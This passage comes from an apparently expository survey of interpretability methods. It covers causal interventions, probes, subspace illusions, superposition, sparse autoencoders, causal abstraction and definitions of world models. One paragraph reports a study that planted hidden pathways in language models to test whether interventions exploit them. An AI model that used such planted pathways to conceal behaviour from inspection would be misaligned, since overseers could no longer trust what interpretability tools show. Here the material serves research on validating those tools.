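| Blocking attention to the top of the stack | 0.967 | 0.014 |

The attention result is very strong, because one link out of many accounts for almost all of the network's success, and the random comparison rules out general damage as the explanation. A swapping experiment gave a consistent result. The researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong type, then copied in activations from the unaltered string at the closing bracket's position. Activations copied from before the second layer's attention restored none of the correct answers, and those copied from after it restored all of them. Only the first of these findings is informative, because copying after the attention makes the rest of the computation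 identical to the clean run, which guarantees the second.

The results for depth and distance are weaker evidence than they look. In attention, each token produces a "query" and a "key", and how well one token's query matches another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89, so those directions do help the network find the right bracket. The probes were trained on the final layer's activations, after attention has been computed, so timing may explain part of the difference between the two results.

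Their own check on the top of the stack raises another doubt. When they removed the probe's direction for the top of the stack from the activations, the effect was much smaller than when they blocked the attention link. Yet the network computes its answer from those activations, so they must carry the type of bracket it is about to close. The removal evidently left usable information behind, which is the failure that Harding's ablate condition is meant to detect. The removals for depth and distance could have failed in the same way.

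A version with English sentences gave similar results. The network had to match a verb to its subject despite intervening nouns, and in three of four training runs, blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the network relied partly on its first layer, and the researchers had to block the link in both layers. One bracket network had also relied on its first layer, so networks trained on the same task can use different layers. The pattern has yet to be tested in much larger networks.

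### Counting: decodability and effect come apart in both directions

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network divides an image into square patches and gives each patch a token. It computes its answer from the final activation of an extra token, called CLS. After training, it counted 1 to 10 shapes without error.

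In the simplest experiment, one image contained shapes A and B and the other contained only A. The researchers swapped activations between the two runs at each layer. In the early layers, copying B's activation into the run without B changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's activation from the two-shape run also had this effect, even though A was present in both images. A's token evidently contained information about the rest of the image by then.

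Linear probes gave a very different impression of where the count was:

| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe recover the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape | Final | Above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

A researcher with only the probes would have picked the shape tokens in the final layers as an important location, but by then the network no longer passes their information to the CLS token. Swapping the CLS token in the middle layers doesn't change the answer, but this doesn't prove that the information in it is useless. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the shapes to the CLS token at that point, so later layers can overwrite whatever the swap puts there.

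Each middle shape token probably carries only part of the count. This explains the results better than supposing that a network can use information it doesn't encode. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from a three-shape run into a one-shape run, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. A probe that reads one token at a time will do badly if the count is spread over several tokens or isn't encoded linearly. Huang and Chang found the general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with a single trained network.

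### A swap that creates its own pathway

A successful swap can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues show this with a slightly larger version of the toy network, which has an extra unit in the middle:

*h = (x, 0, x)*

*y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

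Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, *v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0)*. The original input is 1 and the other is 5, so the projections onto *v* differ by 4/√2 and the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces this output by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, which the network never does by itself. The researcher would see the same output if *v* did carry the input through the network.

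Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". To do so, it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used an automated search to find a direction along which a swap would reverse this information. They searched both the hidden activation of an MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately after attention) and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

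This MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on later computation. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
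| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also found that the direction there was close to the one that the model's later attention was most sensitive to, and that earlier components known to track the names wrote to it. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that is provably disconnected. Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

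Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject directions that are not illusions. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone has only 20% of the full effect, changing the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the third unit as an illusion. Wu and colleagues conclude that Makelov and colleagues discovered ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, which interpretability methods ought to be able to find.

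Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP swap reversed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A change in log-odds can look large without mattering. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, so one can matter without reversing the answer alone. In a further experiment, on recalled facts, they used a single pair of facts to search for a direction. Wu and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect such a direction to work for any other pair.

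Wu and colleagues are right that the split into connected and disconnected parts can't settle the matter alone. Makelov and colleagues concede that the split in the toy network depends on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. But the whole-activation swap is harder to dismiss. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the names, replacing its whole activation should have had at least some of the expected effect.

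The two sides also disagree about how often such cases arise. Liu and Chen (2026) investigated this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour was unchanged, but some interventions could activate them. Liu and Chen then ran the same kind of automated search on a task about choosing "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathway, because it was easier for the search to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

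Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. They repeated each successful intervention while holding later neurons within their normal range, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on activity outside that range. The exception was a subject–verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes looked suspicious when the search was barred from the most obvious directions. However, the check misses nearly all cases in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. In tests with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these successes, compared with 80% to 94% of those that pushed neurons out of range.

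### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can produce activations that would never occur in a normal run, and later layers learned to process only those that do. The subspace illusion is a special case of this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common methods of swapping and steering routinely produce such abnormal activations. Even if each coordinate has a normal value, the combination may be abnormal. For example, if all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1, taking one coordinate from (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

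Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can produce a false positive. It has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their total is above zero. One of the units computes *ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This unit is zero for both class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding that to the first activation for B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network now chooses class A, as a researcher would hope, but only because of a unit it does not normally use to recognise A.

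An abnormal activation may not matter, since a change in directions that later layers ignore doesn't affect the output. Whether it matters also depends on the claim being tested. Someone who only wants to control a model may not care which pathway produces the output, but someone who wants to know what the model normally does should. Distance from normal activations is a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Grant and colleagues also describe changes that look harmless in one context and alter the output in another, so they recommend testing interventions in varied contexts.

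### Backup components

An intervention can also hide a real dependence, because other parts of the network may compensate for what it removes. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from language models while the models were recalling facts. Another attention layer often increased its effect in response, which is surprising because the models never lose a layer in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across ordinary text, even when they removed only a single attention head, one of the parallel attention operations within a layer. The compensation was imperfect, noisy and much stronger for some heads than for others.

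Suppose a component supplies most of the evidence for "Paris" in the normal run, and a backup supplies most of it once that component is removed. Removing the component then hardly changes the output, even though the network used it in the normal run. The removal shows only that the network had another way to produce the answer. McGrath and colleagues ask which of the two we should then hold responsible for the answer. The normal run seems the better guide to which component the network uses. Researchers can find the backup by removing the main component first and then checking which others have become more important.

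### What each result licenses

If a swap or a steering vector changes the output as predicted on new inputs, we can conclude that the direction is sufficient to control that output. This is enough for an engineer who wants to alter a model's behaviour. To conclude that the network normally uses the direction, we also need evidence that other properties stayed the same and that the effect runs through a pathway active in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction is a good example, because swapping the whole activation gave a matching result and they could identify the components that wrote to the direction. A direction found by automated search deserves much less trust if its effect on the output is the only evidence for it.

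If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the output didn't need that direction at that layer for those inputs. To conclude that the network doesn't use the property, a researcher should also train new probes after the removal to check that the information is gone, and look for later components that compensate. It also helps to show that a similar intervention in the same place can change the output, as Sharma and colleagues did with their random subspaces.

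Even then, the conclusion applies only to the task the researcher measured. Sharma and colleagues scored their networks on the type of each closing bracket, which depends only on the top of the stack. But their training strings had a maximum depth, at which the next bracket always had to be a closing one. A network could use depth to predict that a closing bracket must come next, and its score on closing-bracket type would not show this.

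## When an internal pattern counts as a feature or an algorithm

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher must first choose the property, such as the number of open brackets in a string. Many researchers also want to know which properties a network's activations divide into, and what algorithm the network carries out with them. Answering either question requires translating the activations into terms a person can follow. With a flexible enough translation, a researcher can find features and algorithms in almost any network, even one that has learned nothing, so much of the debate is about which translations to allow.

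### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that "feature" is hard to define and consider three options:

- **Any function of the input.** This is too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, but "cat plus car" would count equally, although it looks like a mixture of two features.
- **A property that people can understand.** This fits the examples that researchers have found so far, but it rules out anything we don't understand yet. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described.
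- **A property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.** Detectors for curves turn up in one capable vision model after another, so "curve" is a feature. If a small network has only neurons that mix curves with other things, "curve" can still be a feature of that network.

Elhage and colleagues prefer the definition based on large networks, though they call it slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because a claim about an existing network depends on what a hypothetical larger one would do. Larger networks might also keep dividing properties more finely, without ever reaching a fixed list.

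Many researchers use "feature" for both a property and the internal pattern that represents it. It is clearer to call the property a "feature" and the direction that represents it a "feature direction."

Researchers often call features "concepts" too, a word that suggests more than detection. Someone who has the concept of a dog can think that dogs are mammals, that the animal outside is not a dog, or that there may be a dog in the next room. A direction that is active whenever an image shows a dog is not enough for any of these thoughts. To call it a concept, we would want evidence that the network uses the same direction when a text mentions an absent dog or denies that something is a dog, and that changing the direction changes the conclusions that depend on it. A curve detector is a feature that probably isn't a concept, since it may only feed detectors for larger shapes.

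### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis has two parts, as Elhage and colleagues formulate it. One is that we can break activations down into features that we can understand separately. The other is that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation is a weighted sum:

*h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …*

Here *xᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is present and *vᵢ* is its direction. For example, subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

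The hypothesis allows the feature itself to be a complicated function of the input. A network may need many layers to work out whether a photograph contains a dog, and the hypothesis claims only that it then records the result by adding some multiple of a dog direction to its activations. This format would be convenient because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a direction in a single step. A property in a non-linear format would usually take several layers to extract.

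Feature directions need not line up with neurons. Rotating every activation in a transformer's residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would leave the outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it useful for features to line up with neurons. Even so, many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things.

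Superposition is one explanation. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some interference between them.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The features have opposite directions, so *h = x₁ − x₂*, and *ReLU(h)* and *ReLU(−h)* read them out. If *x₁* is 0.7 and *x₂* is zero, the readouts are 0.7 and 0, which are both correct. If *x₂* is 0.5 instead, the readouts are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. But if each feature is present only 10% of the time, independently of the other, these errors occur only 1% of the time. Ignoring the second feature would cause errors 10% of the time.

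Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1, and the others overlap by about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative interference, and subtracting a small constant removes most of the positive interference. A purely linear network never stored more than two features, however rare they were.

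Neurons that respond to several features are not in themselves evidence of superposition, as Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and a rotation can give each feature its own neuron. Superposition requires more features than neurons, so that no rotation could do this for every feature.

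### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties don't fit on a single line. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite a study by Engels and colleagues that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models, and one by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found numbers arranged in a helix. In the simplest version of the circle, day *d* has two coordinates:

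*(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))*

If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, moving forward three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a full turn, and Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. A line can't do this because it has two ends. Linear probes could easily miss the circle, though. A straight cut can separate any one of the seven points from the other six, so a separate probe for each day would succeed, and a researcher might report seven unrelated features.

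Whether a circular feature contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is stated. Olah and Jermyn argue that linearity is about how features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have. A circle lies in a plane, and a network could add a vector from that plane to an activation just as it adds any other feature's vector.

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer counterexample in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activation encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. If the first symbol had size 1 and the second had size 0.1, the sequence AB would give *v_A + 0.1v_B*, and AA would give *1.1v_A*. Both copies of A lie along the same line, so no direction or plane contains only the first symbol.

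It is unclear how often large language models do anything similar. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that was both non-linear and causally effective. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong, but some of it comes from probes, such as White and colleagues' finding that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than a linear one. Both assessments can be right, because the network may not use the format that helps a probe.

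### Testing a proposed feature

Suppose a researcher proposes that a certain direction stands for legal disclaimers. We can test this in three ways:

1. **Is the direction active whenever the property is present?** Take many tokens from legal disclaimers and count how often it is active.
2. **Is it active only then?** Take many tokens on which it is active and count how many come from legal disclaimers.
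3. **Does it have the expected effect on the output?** Strengthening the direction should make the model more likely to write a disclaimer, weakening it should do the opposite, and unrelated behaviour should stay about the same.

Rare properties often fail the second test. Suppose that 100 tokens out of 100,000 belong to disclaimers, and that the direction is active on 95% of them and on 1% of the others. It is active on 95 tokens from disclaimers and 999 from elsewhere, so only about 9% of the tokens it is active on belong to disclaimers. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations may miss this. Superposition makes some weak, spurious activity likely, so the researcher needs to set a threshold for the test in advance. The samples should also include long conversations, because the meaning of a direction can shift over them.

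The third test is whether the network uses the pattern. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in language models that help produce particular words. The effect of such a neuron on the output may be a better guide to its meaning than the inputs that activate it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random-network baseline

Nobody can propose and test millions of directions by hand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for them automatically. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

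*f = TopK(W_e h + b_e)*

*ĥ = W_d f + b_d*

The function TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible, and requires no labeled data. Each position in *f* is a "latent", and its column in *W_d* is a direction, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers usually name a latent after training, by asking a language model what the texts that activate it have in common.

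In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results reflect what a network has learned by applying the method to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on each model and on versions of it with random weights. The autoencoders' lists had 64 times as many positions as the activations, with only 32 active at once. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's usual list of numbers, so that the same word had different numbers each time it appeared.

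A language model then wrote an explanation of each of 100 latents per autoencoder. To score an explanation, the researchers gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens had activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. The difference between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models.

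The control suggests why this happens. A random network still gives each word a consistent list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "serendipitous", and a language model can easily explain it. Random layers needn't destroy this structure. Let *z* be a list of rarely active features and *D* a matrix whose columns are their directions, so that the activation is *Dz*. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives:

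*W(Dz) = (WD)z*

The same few features are active, but their directions have changed. This covers only the linear part of a layer, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random non-linear layers could also preserve such structure, and perhaps increase it.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference because they measure only whether a description matches a latent's activity. A latent for a single word can get a perfect score even if we learn nothing from it about what the network has learned. The scores also don't measure a latent's effect on the output, and that effect would mean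 little in a random network because its output is already useless. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

The method also doesn't give a stable list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that were identical except for their random starting weights. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Some older designs were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

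Williams and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a single correct list of features. A biologist may divide the same animal into organs, cells or molecules, depending on what needs explaining. This defence works only for features that explain something. If two autoencoders give different lists, we can keep both as long as both support accurate predictions about interventions. Being easy to describe is weak evidence on its own, because features from the random networks were easy to describe too.

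### Matching a network to an algorithm

A list of features doesn't say how a network combines them. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Consider an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

*S = a + b*

*output = S + c*

For the input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 9), *S* is 9 and the output is 18. If the algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3) but *S* is replaced with its value from (4, 5, 9), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

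Suppose we think that some part of a network's activation stands for *S*. We run the network on (4, 5, 9), copy that part, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network carries out our algorithm and we have found the right part, it should also answer 12. We repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 swaps, it is 94%.

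The swaps can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers in normal use. For example, another algorithm might first compute *b + c* and then add *a*. Swapping its intermediate sum between the same two inputs gives 1 + 14 = 15. A network that answers 12 after the swap therefore fits our algorithm but not this one.

A variable in an algorithm can correspond to several neurons together rather than to a single one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example in which the algorithm has to compute whether two numbers are equal. A small handmade network computes *ReLU(x₁ − x₂)* in one unit and *ReLU(x₂ − x₁)* in another. If *x₁* and *x₂* are equal, both units are zero; otherwise, exactly one of them is positive. The variable "equal" therefore corresponds to whether the two units have the same value.

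Trained networks are messier, so researchers add an alignment map. This is a reversible function *φ* that turns the activation *h* into a new list of the same length, in which certain positions stand for *S*. A swap then has three steps:

1. Apply *φ* to the activations from both runs.
2. Copy the positions for *S* from one list into the other.
3. Apply the inverse function *φ⁻¹* to turn the mixed list back into an activation, and let the network continue from there.

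Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains *φ* so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. If *φ* is linear, the search only has to find a suitable rotation. They applied the method to a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. No set of neurons corresponded to "the first pair matches", but after a rotation of the hidden layer, a few coordinates did.

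### With no limits on the map, any network fits any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires *φ* to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if *φ* can be any reversible function, one can match any network to any algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- **Countable inputs.** One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with strings of text.
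- **No collisions.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, there are activations from which the network would produce each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- **Success at the task.** The network gives the right answer to every input.

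These assumptions are fairly mild. Pimentel and colleagues used a similar "no collisions" assumption in their argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost certainly holds for randomly initialised transformers if we ignore rounding. The assumption of reachable outputs could fail, since some language models may have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems rare.

We can see why the theorem holds by considering a network that adds three whole numbers correctly by some unknown method. Each activation comes from only one input, so it determines *a + b*, whether or not the network computes that sum. We can choose *φ* to give each normal activation a code in which every number is unique to that activation. Such codes always exist because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. The number in the position reserved for *S* is then enough to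 identify the whole input, and therefore *a + b*.

A swap combines the *S* position from (4, 5, 9) with the rest of the code from (1, 2, 3). No normal run produces this mixed code, so we are free to choose which activation *φ⁻¹* turns it into. We choose one that makes the later layers output 12. Such an activation exists because every output is reachable, and there are enough of them to give each mixed code a different one. The network then matches the algorithm on every swap, but only because we worked out 9 + 3 ourselves when we built the map.

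The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They adapted a task that Wang and colleagues (2023) had studied in GPT-2, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, the text stops before naming the person Kristi gives it to, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

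With a non-linear map, agreement reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network succeeds at the task. The researchers then followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only later. A linear map's agreement roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

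Flexible maps also erased differences that had looked informative. In a small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps gave much lower agreement at the third layer than at the first, which suggests that the relevant variables are found mainly in the earlier layers. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect agreement at all three layers, and over 80% agreement even when the same network had random weights.

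The non-linear map failed to match one algorithm, which stores the first input and does everything else in one later step. Agreement stayed at about 50%, which is chance. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, it reached more than 99% agreement on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it did not exceed 55% even on the examples it was trained on. The map was probably too small to learn the elaborate function that the proof describes, so practical limits can prevent some false matches even without a rule against them.

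### The older argument about rocks

Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every simple program of a certain kind, and John Searle made a related argument in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the idea with a rock whose temperature passes through *T*, *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3 as it warms in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the others 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. By choosing other labels, we could match the rock to any other sequence.

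The usual reply is that a real computer would also have followed its program in circumstances that didn't arise. A rock at temperature *T* would cool down in the evening instead of moving on to *T* + 1, so it doesn't carry out the program. David Chalmers and Jack Copeland both made this reply in 1996.

Requiring a mapping to hold in other circumstances doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues. Causal abstraction already tests this, since every swap creates a situation that no input produces, and the unrestricted map still passes. Their result is closer to another of Putnam's conclusions. He argued that a system with fixed inputs and outputs still carries out infinitely many programs, because it carries out every program that produces the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues fix the outputs in the same way, by assuming that the network succeeds at its task.

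### Which maps to allow

Philosophers have proposed several further restrictions, and most have a counterpart in interpretability. Chalmers required each part of the program to correspond to a separate physical part. For a network, this would mean separate sets of neurons, which is too strict. The network that compared pairs failed this test even though a simple rotation revealed the algorithm.

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious compromise. It excludes the construction in the proof and still covers circles, since a linear map can isolate a plane. But it assumes in advance how networks encode information, and it would miss variables stored in the way Csordás and colleagues found. Even with linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found that agreement sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so the map may learn part of the task itself. Makelov and colleagues' dispute with Wu and colleagues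 over dormant pathways was also about linear swaps.

One could instead prefer the simplest map that works. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a similar criterion for physical systems, based on the length of the shortest program that can translate the physical description into the computational one. The Pythia results make this attractive, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. But we would need to decide how much agreement to give up for simplicity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Researchers who use probes have had the same problem, and one of their partial remedies, control tasks, can also be used with alignment maps.

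Other restrictions target the most suspicious properties of the proof's map. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires physical states that count as the same computational state to resemble each other, whereas the proof assigns codes without regard to resemblance. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) require a physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The proof's map violates this rule because the position for *S*, which is supposed to hold only *a + b*, identifies the whole input, including *c*, and so reveals the final answer. A trained network could easily violate the rule too, since an activation that really served as the sum might contain traces of *c*. A workable version would have to measure the excess information and allow a little of it.

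Copeland's objection to the rock was that Putnam chooses the labels after seeing what the rock does. A researcher can meet this objection by fixing the map and then testing it on new inputs. How new the inputs are makes a great difference. Sutter and colleagues had always tested their maps on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When they used entirely different names for the test, the match with the random network disappeared:

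| Map and network | New sentences, familiar names | New sentences, new names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-linear map, random network | 100% agreement | Low agreement |
| Non-linear map, trained network | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Linear map, trained network | Nearly 100% agreement | Fairly high agreement |

This is the most promising restriction, because it separates the trained network from the random one without assuming that networks encode everything linearly. It also fits the view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we should choose the permitted maps according to what we want from an explanation, above all successful predictions about new cases. But it can't show that only one algorithm fits. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can match the same network, so a researcher who reports high agreement for (*a + b*) + *c* should also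 test *a* + (*b + c*), with the same kind of map and the same new inputs.

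## A definition of a world model and the evidence from board games and maps

An alignment map connects a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. To show that a network has a world model, a researcher has to connect its activations to the situation that produced its input, such as the position of the discs in a game or the mood of someone writing a review.

### Two uses of the term

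In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act through trial and error, a world model is usually a simulator that engineers build for planning. It takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts what will happen next. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the example of Dreamer, a system that compresses its observations into an internal state and tries out actions in simulated sequences of these states. Dreamer's engineers built the world model into the system, so they know where it is.

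Interpretability researchers look for world models that nobody deliberately built into the network. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Such a representation could show where the pieces are on a board without showing what a move would do to them. A simulator used for planning may contain no world model in this sense. Kori and Russo point out that the internal states of systems like Dreamer need not have any meaning that a person could identify.

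### The definition, one arrow at a time

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a formal definition in the interpretability sense. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. It has five parts:

1. The world, *W*, is the living room with everything in it.
2. An observation function, *α*, turns the world into the network's input, *X*. Here, the camera turns the room into an image.
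3. The lower layers, *f₁*, turn the image into activations, *Z*.
4. The upper layers, *f₂*, turn the activations into the output, *Y*, which consists of commands to the motors.
5. The world model, *M*, is a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

There are two routes to the floor plan. A function *φ* goes there directly from the real room, as a person with a tape measure could. Another function, *g*, reads the position from the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes lead to the same place for every state *w* of the world:

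*φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))*

If the robot is two metres from the north wall and one metre from the east wall, *φ* gives (2, 1). When the network processes the camera image of that scene, *g* applied to its activations must also give (2, 1).

Both *φ* and *g* must be simple, and the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as simple. Otherwise one could pick any *g*, call its output *M*, and define *φ* as the whole path through the camera and the lower layers. The two routes would then agree by construction in every network. Researchers often allow only linear probes or single neurons for *g*. The world often has no mathematical description from which to define *φ*, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest functions that people can understand, which in practice may mean labels from human judges.

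The definition concerns what is inside a network, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

### The sentiment neuron

In OpenAI's review network, the part that tracked sentiment was a single neuron. The definition applies to it as follows:

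| Part | In the review network |
| --- | --- |
| World, *W* | The reviewers, including their feelings |
| Observation, *α* | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input, *X* | The text of a review so far |
| Activations, *Z* | The values of the network's neurons |
| Output, *Y* | The next character |
| Model, *M* | The writer's sentiment |
| From world to model, *φ* | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
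| From activations to model, *g* | Reading off the value of one neuron |

The function *g* is very simple. The weak point is *φ*, which is supposed to start from the reviewer's actual feelings, while the human judges see only the text. If a disappointed customer writes a polite review, the judges' labels and the neuron's output may match but both be incorrect about how the customer felt.

### Conditions that rule out trivial world models

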